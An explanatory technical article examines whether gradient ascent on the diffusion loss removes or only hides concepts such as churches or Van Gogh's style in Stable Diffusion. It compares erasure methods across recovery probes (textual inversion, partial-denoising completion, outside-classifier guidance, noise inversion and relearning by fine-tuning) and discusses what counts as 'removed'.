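# Does gradient ascent on the diffusion loss remove a concept from an image model or only hide it, and how can this be tested?

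## Diffusion models, gradient ascent, and what "removed" can mean

A diffusion model is a neural network that produces images by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. Text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion, the openly released model used in most research on this subject, learn from large collections of captioned pictures. Their owners sometimes want a trained model to stop producing something, such as a painter's style, a trademarked character or a particular photograph. The obvious remedy is to retrain the model without the unwanted pictures, but this takes a great deal of computation. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) gives a figure of 150,000 GPU-hours for training Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers used a filtered collection. Researchers therefore look for ways to change the finished model. One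 of the simplest is gradient ascent, which runs the training in reverse on examples of the unwanted thing. Researchers disagree about whether it removes what the model has learned, hides it, or damages the model so badly that it fails every test.

### How a diffusion model learns and draws

Training starts by spoiling an image. Take a picture $x_0$, pick a step $t$ between 1 and $T$, draw Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same size as the picture, and mix the two:

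$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The constant $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ grows, so early steps leave the picture nearly intact and late ones bury it. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, the paper behind the usual recipe, took $T = 1000$ and a noise schedule that leaves under one per cent of the picture's amplitude at the last step. The network, written $\epsilon_\theta$ with $\theta$ for its weights, receives $x_t$ and $t$ and guesses the noise. The diffusion loss is the mean squared error of that guess:

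$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,t,\,\epsilon}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\big\|^2$$

Each training step samples a picture, a noise level and some noise, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The network can't recover the exact noise, since many combinations of picture and noise give the same $x_t$. Its best prediction is the average of the noise over all these combinations, weighted by how probable each underlying picture is. Training therefore puts knowledge of the world into the weights, because the network can only predict the noise well in a heavily noised picture of a church if it has learned what churches look like.

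Generation runs the other way. The sampler starts from pure noise $x_T$ and repeats, down to $t = 1$,

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

where $\alpha_t = \bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}$ and $z$ is fresh noise, which the sampler leaves out at the last step. In words, it subtracts a small fraction of the predicted noise, rescales, and adds some new noise. Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the image, which a separate decoder turns into pixels at the end. The loss keeps the same form.

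Two further ways of reading the same network matter here; Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, treat them as equivalent descriptions of one process. One uses the score, the gradient of the log density of noised images, which gives the direction in which a small change makes a noised image more probable. The noise prediction estimates it up to a factor:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t) \approx -\,\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

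Subtracting the predicted noise therefore moves an image towards more likely images. Ho and Salimans (2022) point out in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* that the network's output is unconstrained, so its predictions need not be the gradient of any density. This matters little for a well-trained model. It matters more after someone has deliberately altered the weights, because the sampler will still produce images even though the model's predictions may no longer be the score of any distribution.

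The other reading concerns likelihood. Computing exactly how probable a model finds a given picture means summing over every noisy path that could lead to it, so the usual training theory works with the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which can be computed and never exceeds the log-likelihood. Ho and colleagues showed that, apart from constants and the end steps, the terms of this bound are squared noise-prediction errors, each with a weight that depends on $t$. The diffusion loss drops these weights. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, dropping them gave much better pictures. It lowered the FID, which measures the distance between generated and real images, from 13.51 to 3.17. It also made the bound on the negative log-likelihood (NLL) slightly worse, raising it from 3.70 to 3.75 bits per dimension. The loss and the likelihood are therefore related, but a change in one is imperfect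 evidence of a change in the other.

Because the ELBO is only a lower bound on the likelihood, raising it guarantees a higher minimum likelihood, but lowering it does not guarantee that the likelihood falls. Heng and Soh (2023) made this point about forgetting in *Selective Amnesia*. They took a small generator of handwritten digits (a variational autoencoder, an older kind of model with the same sort of bound) and trained it to lower the ELBO of zeros. It kept drawing zeros and drew the other digits worse, even though the training included a term to preserve those digits.

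### How text steers the picture

A text-to-image model receives a caption $c$ as well as the noisy image. A language model first turns the caption into vectors called embeddings, which the denoising network receives through its cross-attention layers. Two matrices, $W_k$ and $W_v$, convert each embedding into a "key" and a "value". Each region of the image supplies a "query", and the better a query matches a key, the more the corresponding value contributes to that region. The remaining layers work on the image itself. Gandikota and colleagues illustrated the difference with two similar pictures of cars, only one of which had the word "car" in its prompt. Cross-attention contributed to the car when the prompt included the word, while self-attention, which relates parts of the image to each other, contributed to it in both pictures.

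Classifier-free guidance strengthens the caption's effect. During training, Ho and Salimans blank out the caption at random, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a caption and with none (written $\varnothing$). At sampling time they exaggerate the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing,t) + g\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing,t)\big], \qquad g > 1$$

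The term in brackets is the change the caption makes to the prediction. A large $g$ produces images that match the caption more closely but vary less. Subtracting the term instead of adding it steers the image away from the caption, and some erasure methods use this.

### Training in reverse

An ordinary training step on a dataset $D$, with a small step size $\eta$, is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta; D)$$

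Gradient ascent, also called NegGrad, replaces the dataset with the forget set $D_f$, the examples the model should lose, and reverses the sign:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta; D_f)$$

Nothing else changes, and the network gets steadily worse at predicting the noise in these pictures. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) used 500 images per concept. It stopped after 60 steps for most concepts, and after 10 for English springer spaniels and garbage trucks, because longer ascent degrades the whole model. *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues, 2025) reports that the predicted noise grows in magnitude, as one would expect of an objective with no optimum, and that the model eventually loses the images it should have kept.

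Hence a common variant, which adds ordinary training on a retain set $D_r$ of examples where the model should stay as it was:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\big[L(\theta; D_r) - \lambda\,L(\theta; D_f)\big]$$

How large should $\lambda$ be? An identity that Alberti and colleagues use gives a feeling for the scale. If the full dataset $D$ holds $n$ images and $k$ of them are to go, then the loss on the rest is

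$$L(\theta; D_r) = \frac{n}{n-k}\,L(\theta; D) - \frac{k}{n-k}\,L(\theta; D_f)$$

Subtracting the forget loss, at exactly this weight, from the loss on the full dataset is therefore the same as ordinary training on the remaining images. For one face among the 30,000 portraits of CelebA-HQ, a dataset used in the paper's experiments, the weight is 1/29,999. At any greater weight, the model is trained against the face rather than just without it. The paper's own method, SISS, exceeds that weight because plain training on the remaining images forgets very slowly, but it keeps the gradient of the ascent term to about a tenth of the size of the other term's gradient to avoid ruining the model.

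### Erasing a concept and unlearning data

The same update is used for two different problems. One is data unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular training images. Those images are known, and the standard for success is clear because the model should behave like a retrained model, meaning one trained from scratch without them. Alberti and colleagues sensibly add that the model may still produce a deleted image if the remaining data would have led to it anyway.

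Concept erasure means changing a model so that it no longer generates a particular object or style. There is no list of training images to forget, because a concept may come from a large and unknown part of the training data, as Gandikota and colleagues note. The forget set is therefore only a stand-in for that data. Lu and colleagues used 500 images generated by the original model instead of training photographs, so gradient ascent raised the loss on the model's own images of churches. The standard of success is also less clear. In *TILDE*, George, Murata and colleagues (2026) take the retrained model as the ideal for concepts too, but observe that the usual erasure objectives never specify a target distribution, which is the distribution of images the model should produce after erasure.

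Most studies compare gradient ascent with methods designed for concepts. ESD (Gandikota and colleagues) trains the network so that the concept's name steers the image away from the concept. Its ESD-x version changes only the cross-attention weights, while ESD-u changes only the other weights. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduced UCE, which requires no training and uses a formula to compute new matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$ that give the concept's name the keys and values of some other text. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced RECE, which repeats UCE's edit on embeddings that still evoke the concept in the edited model. *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a copy of the model to produce the concept,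 then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original. STEREO searches for prompts that bring the concept back and fine-tunes the model against them while trying to preserve everything else. ESD-x, UCE and RECE are still used for comparison, and *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) tests all three.

### Four meanings of "removed"

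People who say that a concept is gone from a model may mean any of four things.

In the weakest sense, a concept has been removed if it no longer appears for ordinary prompts. To test this for churches, someone writes a list of prompts ("a photo of a church", "a village church in winter"), generates images, and checks that churches are absent or rare. Pham and colleagues express this as the highest probability of the concept over a fixed set of prompts. They argue that most existing methods optimise for this measure, which guarantees nothing about prompts outside the set.

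A more demanding claim is that the concept's likelihood is low for any input, including odd phrasings, embeddings that correspond to no words, an empty caption, or a half-finished picture. Pham and colleagues propose measuring how complex an input must be to produce the concept with more than some small probability. Nobody can compute this for a full-size model, so they built a toy model that draws handwritten digits from a "prompt" of eight numbers, and searched the possible prompts on a grid. After they fine-tuned the model to draw other digits when asked for a zero, other prompts still produced zeros with high probability. Subtracting a task vector lowered that probability at every grid resolution they tried.

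A stricter definition of "removed" requires that nothing inside the model encodes the concept. Outputs alone can't establish this. The evidence would have to come from the network's internal activations, or from a relearning test, which measures how quickly churches return when the model is briefly fine-tuned on them. A negative result is hard to interpret because the search may have missed something. It is also unclear where a concept ends, since a network that can draw towers, arched windows and graveyards already encodes most of what makes up a church.

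The last meaning comes from data unlearning, where a concept counts as removed if the edited model behaves like one that was never trained on it. The comparison covers everything the two models produce, including what the edited model generates in place of a church and how well it still generates a barn.

These four standards can't be ranked from weakest to strongest. A model retrained without churches would still know houses and castles, and a long enough description, or a suitable embedding, might well get a passable church out of it. It would meet the retraining standard perfectly but fail the demand for a low likelihood of churches on any input. A network with ruined weights draws no churches whatever the input, and perhaps encodes none, but it fails the retraining standard because it can't draw dogs either.

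Erasing "church" from Stable Diffusion shows how much the meanings of "removed" can differ. Suppose an engineer uses UCE to map "church" to an empty caption, as Lu and colleagues did. The word then produces the same keys and values as an empty caption, so a prompt for a church yields an unrelated picture. Averaged over the concepts they tested, including church, a classifier recognised the erased concept in only 4.4% of the images that UCE-edited models produced from plain prompts. If "removed" means that ordinary prompts no longer produce the concept, the church has been removed.

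The same models did badly when Lu and colleagues tested them without relying on the word. They used textual inversion, which searches for an embedding that evokes the concept while leaving the model's weights unchanged, and the figure rose to 71.2%. Some inputs could therefore still make a church likely. The concept also remained inside the network, because UCE changes only the matrices that process text and leaves the layers that shape a steeple exactly as they were. The edited model also behaves differently from one never trained on churches, since it usually finishes the church when given an image that the original model has taken ten of fifty steps towards one.

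Gradient ascent is not limited to the matrices that process text. It can change any weight that training changed, so it might reach the layers that generate the image. But it might not need to change those layers. Lu and colleagues computed the ascent loss on images together with their captions, and that loss can rise if the network just processes the caption incorrectly. They class gradient ascent as destruction-based removal, which lowers the likelihood of the concept itself, though the update rule is also compatible with their other category, guidance-based avoidance, which only steers the model away from the concept.

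## The case that gradient ascent removes the concept

The update rule alone doesn't show whether gradient ascent destroys a concept or only cuts it off from its name, so the evidence has to come from how edited models behave. Most of it comes from one group of researchers. *Where Do Erased Concepts Go in Diffusion Models?*, a workshop paper by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, distinguished guidance-based avoidance from destruction-based removal and classed gradient ascent as the latter. A longer study by Lu and colleagues, presented at NeurIPS 2025, tested more erasure methods with more probes. On all but one probe, models edited by gradient ascent produced the erased object in fewer than 7% of images. None of the other six methods performed as consistently well.

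### What avoidance and destruction predict

Suppose someone types "church" into an image model. By Bayes' rule, the direction in which the sampler should move the noised image is a sum of two terms:

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t\mid c)=\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t)+\nabla_{x_t}\log p(c\mid x_t)$$

The $p(x_t)$ term points towards images to which the model assigns high probability regardless of the caption. The $p(c\mid x_t)$ term points towards images that fit the caption, and classifier-free guidance amplifies this second term.

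Guidance-based avoidance corrupts the caption term, so the word "church" no longer leads to churches, but the model still gives pictures of churches the same likelihood as before. Destruction-based removal lowers $p(x_t)$ around pictures of churches. Lu and colleagues suggest that the word may then still guide the sampler weakly towards a church, but the sampler ends up at a similar kind of picture whose likelihood is still high.

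If a method only avoids the concept, then anything that bypasses the word, such as a different embedding, a partly denoised image or guidance from an outside classifier, should bring the church back. The pictures that replace the church should also be varied, because without working guidance the model draws whatever it would draw without a prompt. If a method destroys the concept, none of these techniques should bring the church back, and one neighbouring kind of picture should replace it. The model should also get worse at drawing other concepts, because it uses the same weights to draw them.

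The formula is an idealisation, since an edited network's predictions need not be the score of any density. The probes test the consequences of a lowered likelihood and do not compute the likelihood itself. Lu and colleagues word their claim cautiously in the abstract of the NeurIPS version, describing destruction as reducing the unconditional likelihood of the concept, "potentially removing it entirely".

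### Thirteen concepts, seven methods

All the experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4. The researchers erased thirteen concepts, one at a time. Ten were objects: English springer spaniel, airliner, garbage truck, parachute, cassette player, chainsaw, tench (a fish), French horn, golf ball and church. The other three were the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. The NeurIPS study compared gradient ascent with UCE, RECE, ESD-x, ESD-u, task vectors and STEREO.

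Gradient ascent used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and 20 images per step. The usual 60 steps therefore showed the model each of the 500 generated pictures two or three times, and the ten steps for the spaniel and the garbage truck showed it at most 200 of them. This is very little training for a model of this size.

For objects, they used a ResNet-50 image classifier to label each picture, and accuracy is the share of pictures whose top label was the erased object. For styles, they used CLIP, a model that turns pictures and phrases into vectors in the same space. A higher CLIP score means a closer match between a picture and a phrase. The accuracies below therefore cover only the ten objects, and the evidence about Van Gogh rests on CLIP scores. Lu and colleagues doubt that such scores fully capture how far a concept is erased.

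Even with plain prompts, the classifier and CLIP give different results for gradient ascent. The classifier detected the erased object, such as a spaniel or a church, in only 0.6% of the pictures. But the pictures' average CLIP score was 24.3, which means they stayed closer to the erased object than pictures from the other six methods did. STEREO scored 19.6, and the unedited model scored about 30.

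### Looking for another way in

The embedding $v$ that textual inversion looks for is the one that best helps the edited network to denoise pictures of the concept:

$$v^{*}=\arg\min_{v}\;\mathbb{E}_{x_0,t,\epsilon}\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,v,t)\big\|^2$$

This search also minimises the diffusion loss, but over the input rather than the weights. Lu and colleagues used 100 pictures and 3,000 steps per search, then generated images from the embedding they found. Accuracy rose to 71.2% for UCE, 65.9% for ESD-x and 58.2% for RECE, but stayed at 0.6% for gradient ascent. The CLIP score for gradient ascent fell from 24.3 with plain prompts to 22.7, while it rose for all the other methods.

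If gradient ascent only taught the network to mishandle the captions it was trained on, some other embedding should recover the concept, as one does with UCE. The search found none that worked. The training may still have garbled the handling of every embedding that could lead to a church. But it can't have garbled the handling of text in general, because the same models drew other objects correctly about half the time.

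UnlearnDiffAtk, an existing attack, searches for ordinary word fragments to add to the prompt, using the model's own noise predictions to judge whether a candidate fits the concept. It made gradient-ascent models produce the erased object in 6.5% of cases, ten times the rate for plain prompts and more than the 3.7% it achieved against STEREO. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, 2025) searched over starting noise instead and found that many starting points lead back to ablated concepts, so many that complete erasure may be intractable.

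Positive results from searches are also ambiguous, because a long enough optimisation may put the concept into the input instead of finding it in the model. The study's other probes are less prone to this problem, and most of them don't use optimisation.

### Finishing a picture that someone else began

One way to bypass the word is to show the model part of a church. In the inpainting probe, the researchers took a picture of the concept from the unedited model, covered a square in the middle and had the edited model fill it in. The classifier recognised the object in 61.7% of the pictures completed by gradient-ascent models, compared with 69.1% for UCE and 77.7% for the unedited model. At first sight, this counts against removal, because the classifier still recognised the object in most of the pictures that gradient-ascent models completed.

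But the accuracy is for the whole picture, and only a 225-pixel-wide square in each 512 by 512 image changed, which is 19% of the area. A classifier will often recognize a church from the rest of the picture, whatever fills the square. The 16-point difference between gradient ascent and the unedited model is therefore more informative than the 61.7%.

CLIP scores avoid this problem because the researchers computed them only on the covered square. In the workshop paper, gradient ascent had the lowest average score (23.9, against 30.2 for the unedited model), followed by task vectors at 24.8 and ESD-u at 25.9. Lu and colleagues took this as support for the claim that destruction-based methods really remove the model's knowledge. An early version of the longer study reports the same three averages for different methods: 23.9 for ESD-u, 24.8 for gradient ascent and 25.9 for task vectors. This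 looks like a copying error in one of the two papers. If the later order is right, ESD-u, which the researchers class as an avoidance method, did better than gradient ascent, and the newly added STEREO did better still at 22.7. Under either order, the inpainting probe is weak evidence that gradient ascent removes the concept.

Diffusion completion is a better test of the same idea. The unedited model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps with the concept's name as the prompt, and the edited model runs the rest. After ten steps the image has a broad layout, but the edited model still has to add details such as a church's windows and steeple. When the edited model took over at that point, UCE models finished the object in 62.1% of cases, ESD-x models in 54.8%, RECE models in 45.4% and gradient-ascent models in 3.2%. After five steps, the gradient-ascent figure was 1.1%. STEREO, which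 resisted the searches about as well as gradient ascent did, rose from 3.2% after five steps to 21.2% after ten.

*Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026), a later paper on a new erasure method, cites work using both these probes as evidence that many erasure approaches keep traces of the concept. In the completion probe, gradient ascent and task vectors are the exceptions.

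### Adding noise, and pushing from outside

The noise probe adds extra random noise after each denoising step, which might return the sampler to its usual path if an edit has only diverted it. Lu and colleagues report that the erased object appeared under this probe in 30.7% of cases for ESD-x, 21.9% for UCE and 2.7% for gradient ascent. Only STEREO had a lower rate, at 1.1%.

Each of these percentages is based on the best of 24 attempts per prompt. The researchers tried six noise levels with four scalings each, and kept the image that CLIP rated closest to the concept. The 30.7% for ESD-x therefore describes these selected images, not the chance that a single noisy image shows the object. The selection makes the low figure for gradient ascent more impressive, because even 24 tries per prompt almost always failed to produce the object.

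Much of the recovery of concepts erased by the other methods did not need extra noise. An ordinary random sampler (Ho et al.) already brought the object back in 20.4% of ESD-x images and 16.9% of UCE images, compared with 3.6% and 4.4% in the plain-prompt test. The researchers also sketch a proof that noise gives the erased concept a chance above zero of reappearing. But Gaussian noise can in principle turn any picture into any other, so the same would hold for a model never trained on images of churches, and only the size of the chance is informative.

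The NeurIPS version added the probe that comes closest to testing the theory. Lu and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect the concept in half-denoised images. At each denoising step, they shifted the image in the direction that raised the classifier's confidence that the concept was present. This supplies the caption term in the formula above from outside the image model. If an erasure method has corrupted only that term, the church should return, because $p(x_t)$ is intact. If the method has lowered $p(x_t)$ around churches, the shifts should fail to bring the church back.

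The accuracies for this probe come second-hand from a summary of the paper by Lu and colleagues on the website Paper Notes. With the best of 24 guidance strengths, the classifier recovered the object in 45.6% of cases for UCE and 47.8% for ESD-x. Adding noise as well raised these figures to 75.6% and 73.3%, about the rate at which these models draw objects that nobody tried to erase. For gradient ascent, the classifier recovered the object in 3.7% of cases, and in 4.1% with added noise.

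The probe also distinguished gradient ascent from task vectors, which the workshop paper had classed as destroying the concept too. For task vectors, accuracy was only 6.2% with textual inversion but 30.2% with the outside classifier. The table gives percentage accuracies for six of the methods. Lower figures mean better erasure, except in the last row.

| Test | Gradient ascent | STEREO | Task vectors | RECE | ESD-x | UCE |
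|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.6 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Textual inversion | 0.6 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 58.2 | 65.9 | 71.2 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 6.5 | 3.7 | 10.3 | 7.2 | 21.0 | 26.8 |
| Inpainting (whole picture) | 61.7 | 63.8 | 66.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| Completion after 5 steps | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 36.5 | 37.8 | 42.7 |
| Completion after 10 steps | 3.2 | 21.2 | 6.1 | 45.4 | 54.8 | 62.1 |
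| Added noise | 2.7 | 1.1 | 11.0 | 13.0 | 30.7 | 21.9 |
| Outside classifier | 3.7 | 5.8 | 30.2 | 33.3 | 47.8 | 45.6 |
| Outside classifier and noise | 4.1 | 20.3 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 73.3 | 75.6 |
| Unrelated concepts | 52.2 | 52.8 | 60.4 | 71.7 | 71.3 | 75.0 |

The comparison with UCE and ESD-x somewhat favors gradient ascent, because both methods edit the text-processing weights, and nobody would expect that to disturb the layers that draw a steeple. ESD-u is a fairer comparison because it changes the other weights. Textual inversion still recovered the object from ESD-u in 31.8% of cases, and when ESD-u took over pictures after ten steps, it completed 36.9% of them. Being able to change the drawing layers is evidently not enough to make a method resist these probes.

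### What the model draws instead

The two accounts predict different images from a model that no longer draws a church when prompted for one. In the workshop paper, Lu and colleagues prompted each model with the concept's name at successive stages of erasure, generated 25 images per concept and converted them to CLIP vectors. They then measured how far the average of these vectors had moved from the original model's average, and how widely the individual vectors spread around their own average.

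With gradient ascent, the average moved away steadily throughout training, while the spread stayed tight. The model still produced one kind of picture, but a different kind from before. With ESD-x and ESD-u, the average moved early and then levelled off, and the spread widened as the images came to resemble what the model generates without a prompt. With task vectors, the spread also widened, but less than with ESD.

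The workshop paper calls the consistent substitutes "memory sinks". Its clearest example is the English springer spaniel. After gradient ascent, the model drew a different, distinctive dog instead, and kept drawing it under textual inversion, added noise and UnlearnDiffAtk. This would explain the odd CLIP score on plain prompts, because the substitute dog is much closer to a springer spaniel than a random landscape is, even though the classifier rejects it.

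On the removal view, the sink is a region that was already likely in the original model, and the sampler ends there once the spaniel's region is gone. To check this, Lu and colleagues took the edited model's images of a sink and used textual inversion to find an embedding for them in both the original and the edited model. They generated 100 images from each embedding, with the same random seeds, and measured the images' average distance from the sink in CLIP's embedding space. A smaller distance means the model reproduces the sink more consistently.

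| Erased concept | Original model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 4.79 | 6.12 |
| Thomas Kinkade (a painter) | 4.35 | 4.06 |
| English springer spaniel | 2.58 | 6.81 |
| Garbage truck | 2.76 | 3.87 |

They conclude that the sinks existed before the erasure. Their results show that the original model can draw the sinks, but this is weak evidence that the sinks had a *high* likelihood beforehand, because textual inversion is a technique for getting a model to draw whatever is in a handful of example pictures. Although the sink is supposed to attract everything in the edited model, the original model reproduced it more consistently in three of the four cases, by a large margin for the spaniel.

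The tight spread is better evidence, since the avoidance account predicts a wide one. It is consistent with destruction, but it would also fit a network whose predictions for spaniels contain one large, constant error that shifts every picture in the same way. It is also unclear whether the retraining standard requires a tight spread, because nobody in these experiments trained a model without springer spaniels to see whether it generates a single dog or many when prompted with the name.

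### The cost, and what it can explain

Gradient ascent did the most harm to other concepts. For each erased concept, the researchers generated ten images of each of the other twelve. Models edited by gradient ascent produced the right object in 52.2% of cases, compared with 75.0% for UCE. Erasing Van Gogh changed even the images of airliners. This damage raises a difficulty because, as *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) points out, a model that can't produce coherent images is trivially robust.

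General damage of this size does not by itself explain the results. If gradient ascent had made every concept about 30% harder to draw than UCE does, a gradient-ascent model should have completed about 43% of the half-made pictures rather than 3.2%. The damage is heavily concentrated on the erased concept. STEREO harmed unrelated concepts almost as much (52.8%) but still produced the object in about a fifth of cases on two of the probes, so a model can be this badly damaged without resisting them.

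However, this argument has a gap, because the ten objects have little in common and images of a tench reveal little about what happened to concepts related to "church". Gradient ascent might have ruined the model's ability to generate castles, chapels and town halls as well as churches, and the average over fish, chainsaws and golf balls would hardly show it. Lu and colleagues find that destruction-based methods affect related concepts more, and they add that it is unclear how much these concepts should change, for example whether erasing Van Gogh should also weaken the style of Edvard Munch.

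The workshop paper's limitations section suggests a rival explanation. Gandikota and colleagues describe ESD as starting from only the text of the concept, whereas gradient ascent and task vectors work from example images. Pham and colleagues had already proposed that methods are harder to get around when they don't depend on a particular prompt. On this explanation, gradient ascent is robust because its training covers many ways of arriving at a church, whether or not it lowered the likelihood of churches everywhere. The limitations section describes gradient ascent as relying only on visual examples, but the appendix records that each image came with its prompt, so the training also depended on text. Separating the two explanations would require running gradient ascent on the same images with empty captions, or with a single fixed caption, and repeating the probes. The edited models are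 public, including DiffusionConceptErasure's *ga_parachute*, so the comparison would take fairly little extra work.

The researchers' claims grew more modest over time. In the workshop paper, they described a fundamental dichotomy between the two mechanisms. On the project page for the longer study, Lu and colleagues call it a useful distinction, and in the study itself they note that task vectors and STEREO don't fit neatly into either category. On the page for the final version, they conclude that most existing techniques avoid the concept rather than destroy it. Gradient ascent is the best candidate for an exception because of its results on textual inversion, completion and the outside classifier. None of these three tests changes the edited weights, and the suite includes no relearning test, although fine-tuning has brought erased concepts back in other studies.

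## The case that the concept is only hidden

When textual inversion, completion and guidance from an outside classifier fail to bring back a church, they show only that the inputs tried so far don't produce one. The network may still contain most of what it needs to draw a church, and a small change to the weights could make that usable again. Long training spread the knowledge of churches over a great many weights and mixed it with knowledge of houses, towers and stone. Erasure is short by comparison, and it may change how the network responds to a noisy image of a church without removing what it learned about how churches look.

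If the concept is only hidden, a model trained to erase churches should still generate one from some starting noise, and churches should return after a little fine-tuning, even on images without churches. Researchers have tested these predictions on more than a dozen erasure methods, but hardly ever on gradient ascent.

### Starting noise that leads back to a church

If the sampler adds no noise after the start, each starting noise leads to exactly one picture for a given caption. Inversion runs this process backwards to estimate the noise from which the model would have produced a given picture. Rusanovsky inverted pictures of an erased concept through the erased model, using their captions, and then generated images from the resulting noise. If the model reproduces the pictures, and the noise is of a kind that could turn up in ordinary use, the model can still draw the concept.

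Starting noise $z$ consists of $k$ independent standard Gaussian numbers, so its own negative log-likelihood has a simple formula:

$$-\log p(z)=\frac{k}{2}\log 2\pi+\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{k}z_i^2$$

For Stable Diffusion 1.4, $k$ is 16,384, and ordinary noise scores about 23,250, with a standard deviation of about 90. This score measures the likelihood of the noise. The model's likelihood of the picture also depends on how the sampler stretches or squeezes the space around it.

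Rusanovsky found the raw values hard to interpret and used a ratio instead:

$$d=\frac{\mathrm{EMD}(\text{erased concept},\ \text{Gaussian noise})}{\mathrm{EMD}(\text{ordinary photographs},\ \text{Gaussian noise})}$$

The earth mover's distance (EMD) measures how far apart two histograms of these scores are. A ratio near 1 means that pictures of the concept need noise no more unusual than the noise ordinary photographs need. Successful erasure should raise the ratio well above 1.

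The study covered nine erasure methods: ESD, UCE, SalUn, EraseDiff, Scissorhands, Forget-Me-Not, SPM, concept ablation and AdvUnlearn. Seven of them had models with "church" erased, and all seven reproduced the church pictures closely, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio (a measure of pixel-by-pixel agreement) of 28.7 or 28.8 decibels. A classifier recognised a church in 96% of the reproductions. The ratio $d$ ranged from 1.78 for SalUn to 2.17 for Scissorhands. Rusanovsky concludes that erased models do not forget.

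However, the unedited model scored 28.71 decibels, 96% and 2.06. Either erasure left the knowledge of churches intact, or inversion hardly depends on that knowledge. The results for tench suggest that the ratio mostly reflects the type of picture. The unedited model scored 0.52 for tench, although Rusanovsky treats a ratio below 1 as a sign that something is wrong with the model.

A control experiment supports the same conclusion. Rusanovsky cut a church picture into 8-by-8 patches, shuffled them, inverted the shuffled picture through a model with "church" erased, regenerated it and put the patches back in order. The classifier's confidence that the picture showed a church fell from 0.99 to about 0.0001, but the picture's CLIP score fell by only 10%. No model has a concept of shuffled churches, so a model can evidently reproduce much of a picture it has no concept of.

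Inversion worked worse on the jumble than on the intact church. The regenerated jumble matched its source at 15 decibels, compared with 26.3 for the church. The jumble's noise scored 23,890, about seven standard deviations above the average, while the church's scored 23,050, about two below. Inversion can therefore be used to distinguish natural pictures from unnatural ones. But a church would count as natural even for a model trained without churches, because other photographs contain walls, windows and sky. Rusanovsky did not invert churches through such a model, so the experiment can't show how much of the reproduction depends on having learned churches in training.

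The study also found at least ten widely separated starting noises for each of five pictures per concept. Much of this variety comes from the decoder, the part of Stable Diffusion that turns the compressed image into pixels. The study first searched for different compressed images that decode to the same picture, then inverted each of them through the denoising network. The erasure methods do not change the decoder. In this experiment, ESD did make churches harder to reach, with a ratio of 4.47 against 2.94 for the unedited model.

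None of the nine methods is plain gradient ascent, which does so much collateral damage that the ratio would be hard to interpret. Such damage can lower the ratio, which makes it look as if the method failed to erase the concept. When Scissorhands erased "garbage truck", for example, the ratio fell from the unedited model's 1.98 to 1.05, partly because ordinary photographs now needed more unusual noise.

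*Unlearning at the Starting Line* (2026) reports that the same erased model can suppress or show a concept depending on the starting noise, and uses a reward to search for noise that brings the concept out. It found this for ESD and for Receler, which adds small trained modules to the network. The test avoids the problem of copying because it does not start from a picture of the concept. An erased model that draws the concept from only a plain prompt and noise must still contain some of it. Neither ESD nor Receler uses gradient ascent, so the finding has no direct bearing on it.

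### Teaching the concept again

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, fine-tuned models from which ESD or UCE had erased one of ten objects or five painters' styles. They used two kinds of fine-tuning. DreamBooth, an existing technique for teaching a model a new subject from a few pictures, ran for 500 steps. The other kind reversed ESD's own objective for about 200 steps, training the network towards the target

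$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c^{*},t)+\gamma\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing,t)\big]$$

where $c$ might be "a photo of a church", $c^{*}$ "a photo of a building", and $\gamma$ sets how strongly to push towards the church.

The unedited model drew the requested object in 74.9% of images. ESD reduced this to 0.5%, and the reversed objective brought it back to 76.7%. For churches alone, the figures were 77.0%, 4.8% and 74.5%. DreamBooth brought the ESD models back to 47.0% on average. In UCE models, the reversed objective raised the rate from 11.2% to 48.8%, and DreamBooth raised it to 58.3%. (The study's text gives 59.03% instead of 48.8%, but its results for the ten objects average 48.8%.) Restoring the cassette player took less than seven minutes on one graphics card.

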